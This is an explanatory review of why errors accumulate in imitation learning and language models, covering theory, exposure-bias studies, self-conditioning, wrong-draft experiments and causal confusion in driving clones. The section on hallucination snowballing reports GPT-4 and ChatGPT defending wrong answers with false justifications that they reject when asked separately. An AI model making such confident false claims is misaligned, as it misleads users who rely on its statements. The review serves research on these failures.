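Rohatgi and colleagues prove that changing the loss for each token does not solve the problem in general, because every method that minimizes a sum of losses over tokens can have an error larger than the best policy's by a factor of order H. This result is less worrying than it sounds. The proof uses a class of policies with separate parameters for each step, and the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only 2⁻ᴴ. At 100 tokens, even a hundredfold increase leaves an error of about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. Rohatgi and colleagues note this weakness, and the result for the log loss is more relevant to practice.

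The training texts contain enough information to avoid the growth, but using it is computationally hard. A method called the ρ-estimator compares policies on whole texts and replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1, so no single text can dominate the choice. Its error stays within a constant factor of the best available policy's, whatever the length. But it has to compare each policy with the alternative that beats it by the most, which is impractical for large networks. Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant even for much simpler models with fixed features and a linear output layer.

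### When the expert makes slips

The theorem of Foster and colleagues compares the learner with the expert who produced the data, including the expert's mistakes. Someone training a model to do mathematics would rather match that expert without the mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues study this goal with their noisy expert, who departs from a clean policy with probability η at each step.

Their formal theorem bounds the squared Hellinger distance to the clean expert by a constant times

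(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where κ limits how much more probability the noise gives to an action than the policies themselves do. For a deterministic expert, κ is 1. The number of texts needed therefore grows as (1 − η) to the power of −(H + 2), while the size of the class and the desired accuracy are ordinary factors outside the exponent. A nearly matching lower bound shows that in the worst case no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth, even if it knows η and the noise distribution.

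| Slips per token (η) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 24,000 | 4.5 × 10⁴³ |

The table gives the value of the exponential factor, which is small while a text contains about one slip on average but becomes impractically large soon beyond that. This is because a record has no slips in its first H steps with probability (1 − η)^H. If one slip ruins everything that follows, only the rare records without slips show what the clean expert does near the end of a long task.

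A learner does much better if it can write a text itself and query the noisy expert for its choice at each step. After a correct beginning of any length, the expert's reply comes from the clean policy with probability at least 1 − η, so the useful part of the feedback doesn't shrink with H. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in general, on the order of H² log |Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²) rounds are enough for a squared distance of ε, where one round is one such text with the expert's replies at all H steps.

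They tested the idea on a task in which a small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes down each running total. When the expert made no errors, behavior cloning learned fastest. In the noisy version, each total had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random digit, and after the first wrong total all later ones were random. Only about 3 in 1,000 records were free of errors, and behavior cloning learned nothing from 3 million records.

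Ordinary on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes and a teacher model gives feedback on each token, also failed. The student sampled its tokens at random, and one early error made all later feedback useless. Two variants in which the student always wrote its most probable token reached perfect accuracy. So the feedback must cover the situations the student gets into, and the teacher must also be able to handle those situations correctly.

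The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. With ordinary sampling, the teacher solved 60% of them. To create a noisy teacher, Sriraman and colleagues raised the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of sampling, from 1 to 4. The teacher then solved none of the problems and often produced random characters.

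Behavior cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation also ended at 0% with this teacher, below the student's initial 9%. Only the variants with the most-probable-token rule improved on the initial score. With the clean teacher, every on-policy method clearly beat behavior cloning, and the best reached about 40%. Misspecification might explain that advantage, since the student was much smaller than its teacher, but noise can't.

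Both kinds of noise are much harsher than the slips in most human writing. A person who misspells a word usually continues as if he had spelled it correctly, so the rest of the page still shows what a careful writer would do. In the addition task, Sriraman and colleagues found that a little noise helped behavior cloning in some settings. The exponential result is most relevant to long arguments in which the writer makes a mistake early and builds on it without noticing.

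### Steering angles and tokens

For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a much more pessimistic result. They consider physical systems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even then, a smooth and deterministic imitator's error in operation can be exponentially larger, as a function of H, than its error on the recordings, because its corrections can be slightly wrong in a way that makes deviations grow. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, a deviation of 0.001 becomes about 14 after 100 steps.

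This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem. If the expert turns the wheel by exactly 3 degrees and the clone by 3.01, the two deterministic policies have no action in common, and the squared Hellinger distance has its maximum value of 2. The theorem still holds but gives no useful bound. With tokens, a model can match the expert exactly, and when it does, there is no small deviation to grow.

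Simchowitz and colleagues also identify policies to which their result need not apply, including those that use the history of the episode and those whose randomness depends strongly on the situation. Language models have both properties. Errors also don't grow exponentially in every continuous task, and Walker2d is one exception. Evidence that robots drift off course is therefore a poor guide to how quickly errors should grow in text.

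### Which conditions does human text meet?

Shared parameters are the easiest condition to check, and transformers have them. Whether the total cost has a limit depends on how the text is judged. If a mathematical answer is marked only as right or wrong, length has no direct effect. If a reader counts the false statements in a book, the possible cost grows with the book's length, and the weaker guarantee applies because writers are unpredictable.

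Human text probably fails the requirement that the class contain the expert, because the probability of the next token given the text so far can be very hard to compute. For example, some web pages list a large number followed by its prime factors, which the writer found with a program. To predict such a page as well as possible, a model would have to factor the number before writing the first factor. Writers' private knowledge doesn't cause this failure, because the expert in the theorem is the distribution of text, which gives each next token a probability whatever the writer knew.

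A finite network will therefore have some excess loss that more training text can't remove. Its effect on long texts depends on where it occurs. If it is limited to a few hard tokens, such as prime factors, the total may stay small however long the text is. If keeping a long argument consistent takes more capacity than the network has, as the bracket experiment suggests, the excess will grow with length. The theory allows both, and a model may well have the first problem in news reports and the second in proofs.

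Slips in human writing weaken the guarantee only when developers want a model that writes better than its sources.

These questions are hard to settle by measuring excess loss, because engineers can measure a model's total log loss on human text but can't tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the unpredictability of the writers. They could if another language model had written the training texts, since its probabilities are known. They could then plot a student model's excess loss against length, and it would level off if the student could match its teacher. For human text, researchers have to look at what models write.

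## Do language models err more after their own errors?

In most experiments, language models make more mistakes when their context already contains some, though the effect ranges from almost nothing to the loss of most of their accuracy. It is harder to say whether exposure bias is responsible, because most researchers insert errors that the model didn't make and so measure its response to wrong text in general.

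### Continuing human text and its own

If exposure bias does harm, a model should write worse when it continues its own text than when it continues a person's. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on half of a large collection of Wikipedia articles and kept the other half for comparison. They then had the model continue openings of 20 to 60 words, some from real articles and some that it had generated, and scored the continuations by how many short phrases they shared with real text.

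If errors accumulate, human openings should lead to better continuations than model-written ones, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening. Neither happened to any important degree. The ratio of the continuations' scores stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, where 1 means no difference. Human openings beat openings with shuffled words by 6% to 10%, so the score can detect damage. He and colleagues also compared next-word probabilities and found a difference of only 1% to 2%. The model wrote reasonable text even after shuffled words, an ability they called *self-recovery*.

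Arora and colleagues studied longer texts and came to the opposite conclusion. They used a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to extend 20,000 Wikipedia openings from 50 tokens to 512. To measure the error at each token, they needed to know how a human would have continued the text the model had generated so far. As a stand-in for the human, they used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from the copy's.

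If errors did not lead to more errors, the model's errors would add up to the same total on its own texts as on human ones. With ordinary sampling, the total was 39% higher on its own texts. It was 61% higher when the model always chose its most probable token, a setting in which it also tended to fall into repetition loops. The percentage excess grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so the total grew almost quadratically.

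The highest total error in this experiment was 1.7 times what it would have been without accumulation, far below the 512 times that Ross and Bagnell's worst case gives for 512 tokens. If the excess under ordinary sampling grows in proportion to length, it would be about 5% at 60 tokens, which isn't far from the 1% to 2% that He and colleagues found. Text length may therefore explain much of the disagreement, although the two measures aren't the same. The copy of GPT-2 is also a weak substitute for a person because it too learned by teacher forcing, so when the two models disagree in a strange context, we can't tell which is wrong.

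Arora and colleagues also explained why perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, misses the accumulation of errors. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token on human text that the model hasn't seen. The model makes every prediction from human text, so perplexity doesn't measure its errors in contexts it wrote itself. Across different text lengths, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error in human contexts, but only 0.40 with the average error in the model's own. The first correlation is almost guaranteed, because in theory the two quantities differ only by a constant. The second comes from a single model, so we can't infer from it whether models with lower perplexity accumulate less error.

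### Defending a wrong answer

These experiments measure small shifts in probability, while *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) examines plain false statements. The paper tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Over 95% of the time, the first token of the reply was "yes" or "no", before any working. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, and both always went on to justify the wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9,685.

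Zhang and colleagues then started a new conversation and asked each model about its false claim alone, such as whether 13 divides the number. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 87%. So in most cases the model could identify the claim as false but made it anyway after committing to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues call this *hallucination snowballing* and consider exposure bias the likely cause.

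Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced the average error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. Reasoning before answering prevented most of the first mistakes, but it did less to stop one mistake from leading to another. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, and 55 of them contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

The recognition rates probably overstate what the models knew while they were answering. Checking whether 13 divides a number is easier than finding a factor. Also, all the numbers in the set were prime, so "no" was the correct reply to every follow-up question about divisibility. A model with a habit of answering "no" would make the original mistake and then seem to recognize it. That habit can't explain the results for flights and senators, where the original mistake was a "yes" and GPT-4 still rejected 94% of its false claims about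 flights and 74% of those about senators.

### A running total with a falsified history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that is easy at every step and hard only because it is long. The model's prompt includes a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

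A turn counts as correct if the model changes the total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. Suppose the total should be 57 but the model has replied 67. If the next word is worth −40, the correct reply is 27. One error therefore doesn't automatically make later turns wrong, so any rise in the error rate must come from the model's behavior.

Qwen3-32B was the best of the small and medium-sized models that replied without reasoning. It was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that many failures, which is higher than the model's first-turn error rate, so the rate must have risen. Direct measurements confirmed that accuracy per turn declined, whereas LeCun's formula assumes a constant error rate.

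The decline could be due to the mistakes in the context or to the context's length. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with ones they had generated themselves, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than on the first turn with a fully correct history, length is responsible. Any further drop as the share of wrong replies rises is due to the errors.

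Both effects appeared in the smaller models. Larger models handled length better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained only correct replies. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of wrong replies rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It didn't shrink with model size and, if anything, grew.

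Tests with irrelevant text support the view that errors in the context matter more than the extra text itself. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added text unrelated to the task when testing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and their average accuracy changed by about 2 percentage points at most. Individual answers did change, but the changes largely canceled out.

Reasoning made a large difference only in models trained to do it. Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps were still sensitive to errors in the history. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before replying, kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier reply was wrong.

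Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deletes a thinking model's earlier reasoning from the context, which may let it approach each turn afresh. The second explanation fits the reasoning they saw, which didn't refer to the earlier replies. A model that adds up all the numbers again from the list of words doesn't use the earlier totals, so errors in them don't affect it. Deleting all but the most recent turns also helped a Gemma 3 model without such training keep going longer.

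Reasoning also allowed much longer calculations within a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four additions when it had to answer without reasoning first, while GPT-5 completed 2,176 with an accuracy of at least 80%. If GPT-5 could not correct its errors, that accuracy would imply at most about one error per 9,750 additions.

The task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in an online shopping test and 20% in a test of general assistance. These figures are rough because an agent that repeats a failed action may be imitating its earlier mistake or may be unable to find an alternative.

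### Wrong drafts

Developers often give a model its earlier attempt and ask for a better one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works when the attempt is wrong. They used 11 reasoning models and 8 benchmarks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two tests of general and scientific knowledge, a test of code reasoning, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

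The drafts were failed attempts by the three best open-weight models on each benchmark, taken only from problems that these models had solved at least twice and failed at least twice. The model under test read one or two drafts, checked each step by step, declared it correct or incorrect, and then wrote its own solution. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 16 attempts at each problem. For the last column, the prompt included repeated statements that the draft was incorrect.

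| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One draft, labeled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 99 | 98 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 85 | 86 | Not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 80 | 65 | 65 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 49 | 49 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59 | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 37 | 41 | 43 |

Over the four mathematics competitions, one wrong draft lowered accuracy by an average of about 2 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 3 for GPT-5 and 33 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. This gap may not mean that frontier models resist errors better in general. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that were hard for open-weight models, and Gemini 3 Pro solved about 96% of them on its own. The drafts also came from weaker models, so their mistakes may have been easy for Gemini 3 Pro to find. A fair test would use problems that Gemini 3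 Pro fails half the time, with its own failed attempts as drafts.

The instruction to check the draft caused part of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in accuracy. After a wrong draft, the model solved 42% of the tournament problems without that instruction and 21% with it. The wrong draft alone lowered accuracy by about 16 points, and the instruction lowered it by about another 22. Other models reacted differently, and Nemotron-32B did worse on the science questions without the instruction.

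If the models simply trusted the draft too much, labeling it as wrong should solve the problem. It did on the multiple-choice general knowledge test, where Nemotron-32B fell from 67% to 33% after an unlabeled wrong draft but rose to 80% after a labeled one, presumably because the label ruled out an option. On the tournament problems, the label recovered about three quarters of Nemotron-32B's loss but only about a sixth of GPT-OSS-20B's, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it. Trust in the draft can't explain the two GPT-OSS results.

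Cheng and colleagues also looked at cases where the model itself had declared the draft incorrect. In these cases, Nemotron-32B solved 86% of the tournament problems, slightly more than with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B solved only 34%. They point out that these cases are skewed toward runs that went well, which makes the 34% more striking. On the Game of 24, however, GPT-OSS-20B did as well as without a draft once it had recognized the error, so its weakness depends on the task.

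The Game of 24 also shows that models don't start from scratch after rejecting a draft. A solution such as (6 − 2) × (5 + 1) has the structure of a tree, and a program can count how many changes turn one tree into another. Models that had seen a wrong draft wrote solutions closer to it than models that hadn't, even when the prompt no longer gave them permission to reuse its ideas. This similarity isn't necessarily a mistake, since a good solution may differ from a bad one by a single operation.

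In a final experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its latest attempt, whether right or wrong, and its accuracy declined from round to round. When it instead made independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose. Of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, this one comes closest to testing how a model responds to its own errors, and the harm from those errors clearly outweighed the benefit of revising.

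### Repeated mistakes and their supposed author

The drafts in these tests are in the user's message, and the model isn't told who wrote them. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) varied the supposed author in *Pigeonholing*. In some conversations, the user suggested a wrong answer. In others, the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user asked the same question again.

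On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% after a wrong suggestion from the user and 37% after mistakes presented as their own. On programming problems, the drops were 45% and 36%. But on controversial issues, the models adopted the view they normally reject in 28% of replies when it appeared to be their own earlier answer and in 18% when it came from the user. So models don't seem to be consistently more sensitive to their own errors than to other people's.

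Repeated mistakes lowered accuracy further. Small open-weight models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one earlier mistake and 24% to 62% after five. They also tended to repeat the wrong answer they were given. On hard four-option science questions, 70% of Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers matched the supplied one after two earlier mistakes, and 99% did after ten. About a third would match if the supplied answer had no influence. Nam and colleagues had picked the wrong options at random, so a mistake doesn't have to be plausible to mislead these models.

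Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models whose accuracy fell in this study, but in the tests by Cheng and colleagues one wrong draft lowered its score by at most 5 points. This could be partly because Nam and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 2,048 tokens, repeated the mistake over several turns and didn't ask for a check. Robustness evidently depends on the setting as well as on the model. The newest models in these two studies, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the models now in use, which may behave differently.

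### Carrying on after a wrong step

Models often ignore an error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a model's written reasoning on problems it had solved correctly, made one step wrong, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. On school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 94.5% of cases. It reached a wrong answer in 3.9% and wrote that something was wrong in the remaining 1.6%.

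The model recovered from the errors less often on harder problems. It reached a wrong answer in 22% of cases on a test of general knowledge and 41% on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Some of these failures may have been unrelated to the altered step, because a model that solves a hard problem once doesn't always solve it again. But the wrong answers tended to reuse words from the altered step, which suggests that the step often caused them.

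Jia and Mu also found that a problem's difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. A false number led to a wrong answer about 16 times as often in multistep arithmetic as in the school problems. A wrong step is much more damaging in a hard problem because the model needs its written steps to get the answer. It can answer an easy problem directly from the question, so the steps hardly matter there.

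Nam and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's initial accuracy on a problem and its accuracy after seeing wrong answers. The two results may be compatible because the studies used different kinds of errors. A false step affects the result only if the model builds on it, which may be less likely on an easy problem, whereas the model can copy a finished answer however easy the problem is.

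DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a reasoning model, followed the false steps less often than Gemma did. The false steps were in the current reasoning, so deleting old reasoning between turns can't explain the difference. Training must have contributed to it.

### Why reasoning helped in one test but not the other

Sinha and colleagues conclude that thinking removes the effect of earlier errors, while Cheng and colleagues find a clear effect in models that think. Both studies include Qwen3 models in thinking mode, so the disagreement must come mainly from the tasks they gave the models.

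One difference between the experiments is how much the earlier text contained. In the running-total task, it was a list of numbers, which the model could ignore by adding everything up again. Cheng and colleagues gave the model a complete argument and told it to work through each step, so the model had already written many tokens about a wrong solution before it began its own.

The models also had more reason to use the drafts. A model that can add two numbers almost perfectly gains nothing by consulting earlier totals, but good models sometimes fail the competition problems, so a draft is useful evidence. When Cheng and colleagues supplied correct drafts, accuracy generally rose by a lot. It is therefore sensible for a model to give a draft some weight when it doesn't know whether the draft is right. But the main experiment contained only wrong drafts, so giving them any weight did harm.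 This explains part of the decline, but not the declines that remained when the drafts were clearly labeled.

The studies also differed in where the errors came from. Sinha and colleagues used a program to insert wrong totals. Cheng and colleagues sampled their drafts from capable models, so the drafts contained mistakes that such models make and may accept as correct. Some of the drafts came from the model under test.

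An experimenter could separate these factors by giving one model the same problems with a wrong final answer alone, a complete wrong solution by another model, or a wrong solution of its own. If the solutions misled Qwen3-32B but the bare answers did not, the likely cause would be the amount of wrong reasoning in the context.

### Would a perfect predictor do the same?

A model that makes more errors after an error hasn't necessarily learned badly. Suppose half of all writers make a mistake on 1% of steps and the other half on 20%, and that no writer's error rate ever changes. A model that predicts their texts perfectly still has to estimate from the text so far which kind of writer produced it. An error makes the 20% kind more likely, so the model then predicts more errors.

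| Text so far | Probability that the writer is careless | Probability of an error at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 10.5% |
| One error | 95% | 19% |
| Ten correct steps | 11% | 3% |
| Ten correct steps, then an error | 70% | 14% |

After ten correct steps, a single mistake makes another mistake almost five times as likely. This happens even though the model has learned its task perfectly and its texts have exactly the same statistics as the writers' texts. When the model samples a mistake, it continues as a careless writer would. This is a case of self-delusion, because the model's own mistake carries no information about any writer.

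This gives a way to tell the two explanations apart. If errors follow errors because the model learned badly and is now in an unfamiliar context, the effect should shrink as models get better at prediction. If the model is correctly predicting that careless text continues carelessly, the effect should persist or grow. Self-conditioning didn't shrink in larger models, which favors the second explanation. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model drifts toward a personality that makes errors. The evidence is limited, though, because the largest models they tested came from different developers and had all been post-trained.

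Other results also look like good prediction. Someone who has given the same answer five times without objection will probably give it a sixth time, so a model that does the same is imitating people reasonably well, even if its advice is poor. Snowballing also fits this explanation, because writers who begin with "No, this number isn't prime" usually go on to name its factors. If the number is prime, any factors the model then names will be false.

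Explicit labels are harder to explain this way. When people write that a solution is wrong, they often follow with a better one, so a good predictor of human text should improve after reading such a label. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy on the tournament problems, which looks more like a failure to use the information. Its small size or particular post-training might be the cause, although the smaller Nemotron-7B lost only 4 points on the same problems after a labeled draft.

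### Which experiments test exposure bias?

Measuring the effect of exposure bias requires comparing the same model when it continues human text and when it continues its own. Most of the experiments make a different comparison.

| Experiment | Conditions compared | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Human openings and the model's own | The model |
| Arora and colleagues | Human texts and the model's own | The model |
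| Zhang and colleagues | A claim after a wrong answer and on its own | The model |
| Sinha and colleagues | Histories with few and many errors | A program |
| Cheng and colleagues | A wrong draft and no draft | The model or other models |
| Nam and colleagues | A wrong answer and none | The model or random choice |
| Jia and Mu | Reasoning before and after a false step | The researchers |

Only the two oldest studies make the right comparison, and they used small models that predate chatbots. They found excess error of about 1% to 70%, depending on the length of the text and the method of choosing tokens. The newer experiments show larger effects, but in every one the model might do just as badly after the same errors in human-written text.

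A better test would give a current base model two sets of contexts with the same number and kinds of errors, one set written by people and the other by the model. Exposure bias predicts more mistakes after the model's own contexts. If the model does equally badly after both, errors in general are the problem. Nam and colleagues came closest to this test by varying the supposed author of a mistake, and their mixed results give little support to the idea that a model's own errors lead to more mistakes than other errors do. But they changed only the label on the mistake, and a model's real mistakes may differ from human ones in ways a label doesn't capture.

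### How do people compare?

The newer studies don't answer this, because neither Sinha and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues gave their tasks to people. Sinha and colleagues write that humans typically get better at a task with practice, whereas the models got worse. That is probably true of a person who learns from doing the work, but it doesn't predict what someone would do if given a page of false totals to continue. They might add each number to the last total and ignore the rest, or notice that the sums are wrong and start again.

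People may be more like the models in how they respond to drafts. Cheng and colleagues cite research on *anchoring*, going back to Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, in which information keeps influencing people's judgments even after they learn that it is wrong. A student who has just read a convincing but mistaken proof could well have trouble thinking of a different approach. These studies don't show whether the student would lose 3 points, like GPT-5, or 33, like GPT-OSS-20B. Contextual drag is a known weakness of some models, but we won't know whether people differ from them until someone gives people the same problems and drafts, with and without the labels.

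## Do imitators learn the wrong reasons for an action?

An imitator can predict an expert's recorded actions almost perfectly while relying on a cue that had no influence on the expert, a failure called causal confusion. Researchers have found it repeatedly in simulated robots, driving programs and video games. Evidence from language models is scarce, and the clearest related failure comes from an artificial planning task, in which models learn to infer each step from the part of the answer they are shown during training.

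### How an extra input can stop a car

De Haan and colleagues divide the learner's input into causes, which influence the expert's action, and nuisance variables, which don't. In the brake-light example, a driver brakes for pedestrians, which turns on a light on the dashboard. The light is a nuisance variable, but it predicts braking well because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking.

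An *intervention*, written do(·), sets a variable from outside. In the recordings, the probability of braking when the light is on is close to 1. If a mechanic switched the light on, the driver would drive as before, so the probability of braking given do(light on) is only the driver's ordinary rate of braking. A policy that controls the car needs the probabilities under intervention, because the light no longer depends on what a human did.

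A small calculation shows why training favors the wrong cue. Suppose the camera records 20 frames a second, and the driver switches between the brake and the accelerator every five seconds on average, based only on whether the road is clear. The action then changes in one frame out of 100. Suppose also that the network judges the road correctly in 97% of frames, with independent errors, and that the light shows the driver's previous action. Copying the previous action then gives the right answer in 99% of frames, compared with 97% for judging the road.

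If the road looks clear but the light is on, either the driver is about to accelerate (0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097) or the network has misclassified the road (0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297). The probability that the driver accelerates is therefore 0.0097 / (0.0097 + 0.0297), or about 25%, so braking remains the better prediction.

| | Road only | Road and brake light |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions on the recordings | 97% | 99% |
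| Log loss per frame | 0.135 nats | 0.025 nats |
| Chance per frame of starting on a clear road, if the policy takes the most probable action | 97% | 0% |
| The same, if the policy samples its action | 94% | 24% |

The extra input cuts the loss by more than four fifths, but the car never moves. The 25% figure is accurate for the recordings, but it misleads the clone because the light now reflects the clone's own last action, which gives no information about the road. The problem is much milder if the clone samples its actions, since the car then starts after about four frames, or a fifth of a second.

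The result also depends on the frame rate. At one frame per second, the driver's action changes in one frame out of five, and the same calculation gives an 89% probability of accelerating. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) also note in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* that copying past actions is a worse problem at higher frequencies.

### Putting the previous action on the screen

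De Haan and colleagues produced this effect deliberately in five tasks. Two were simulated control problems, MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), and three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version, the learner's input included the previous action, which the games showed as a small number in the corner of the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the previous action in the control tasks, and the games showed no number. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

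Policies that were not given the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed to catch up. This difference could not be detected from prediction error, because every policy predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the policy with the number on its screen predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it, but played worse.

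The same pattern appears when nobody has deliberately added a misleading cue. De Haan and colleagues reprint results by Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both received overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out recordings | 0.83 | 0.99 |
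| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely, but all three measures of driving favor the network with less information.

To repair such policies, de Haan and colleagues search for the inputs that really matter:

1. During training, a random mask hides some of the input features, and the network learns to act under every mask. Each mask represents a hypothesis about which features are causes.
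2. The policy then plays an episode under one mask, and the program records the total reward. Alternatively, an expert labels the states on which the masks disagree most.
3. A linear regression estimates how much each feature contributes to success, and the program tries promising masks more often.
4. The final policy keeps the best mask.

With n features there are 2ⁿ masks, or about a billion for the 30 features used in Pong, so the regression scores each feature separately. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes were enough to find the true causes. Querying an expert also worked on those two tasks and took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands for Hopper. Expert queries didn't work for the Atari games, where agreement with the expert was a poor predictor of the score.

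The method depends on features that correspond to separate things in the world. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by rotating them, the reward after querying the expert fell from −140 to −165. The method also needs a reward or an expert after the recordings end, so its results don't show that recordings alone can reveal the causes.

### Copycats and stationary cars

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trace many cases of causal confusion to one nuisance variable, the expert's previous action. A driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green. A policy that repeats the last action is wrong in only one frame of that recording, but it would wait at the light forever. Wen and colleagues expect this *copycat problem* when the expert's actions are strongly correlated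 over time and the learner can work out the previous action from its input, for example by comparing two successive frames.

One test of the idea used six simulated robots whose policies received the current observation and the one before. A separate network then predicted each action from the previous nine. Its squared error was lower for the clone than for the expert in every task, by a factor of about 3 for HalfCheetah, 8 for Hopper and almost 40 for Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move. A Walker2d clone fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

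Across the six tasks, the clones with the most predictable actions also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. Failure may cause some of this predictability, since a robot that is lying on the ground or never starts also has predictable actions. But the walker does seem to fall directly because of repetition.

Wen and colleagues' remedy discourages the policy from keeping information about the previous action unless the current action contains the same information. It improved performance and needs no expert or practice runs, but someone has to know in advance which cue is misleading.

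*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure called the *inertia problem*. A driving policy that receives the car's speed as an input learns to keep a stationary car stationary. Human drivers usually stop for a reason that lasts a while, so zero speed is a good predictor of continued waiting. When the policy stops for no good reason, its speed is also zero, so it stays stopped.

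### Is the problem causal?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. An observed state s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). Spencer and colleagues argue that the two are equal in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues because the learner can observe every relevant variable. With unlimited recordings that cover every situation, behavior cloning would learn the right action for each situation, including a clear road with the brake light on.

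On this view, the clone fails because it has too little data or can't represent the expert's policy. It makes most of its errors in situations that are rare in the recordings, and its own actions then make those situations common. Statisticians call such a change in the distribution of inputs *covariate shift*. In the calculation above, a clear road with the light on occurs in one recorded frame out of 200, when the driver sets off after a stop, but the stuck clone is always in that situation.

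Spencer and colleagues turn this ratio into a bound. If the learner reaches no situation more than C times as often as the expert, it does worse than the expert by at most CuεH or εH², whichever is smaller, where u again measures how much a single mistake can hurt performance if the expert takes over. For ε = 0.001, H = 1,000 and u = 1, the limit is 10 when C is 10 and 200 when C is 200, compared with 1,000 from the classical bound. So cloning is much safer when the expert occasionally visits the awkward situations, even if the clone can't match the expert exactly.

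The calculation also shows when the objection stops applying. If the network always judged the road correctly, it would accelerate on a clear road whatever the light showed, but with imperfect vision it stays stopped no matter how many recordings it trains on. The driver's clear view of the road is then a hidden variable, and Spencer and colleagues concede that a truly unobserved confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

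The two explanations therefore predict different effects from adding demonstrations. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, some of the confused policies caught up when given more demonstrations, but others didn't within the range tested.

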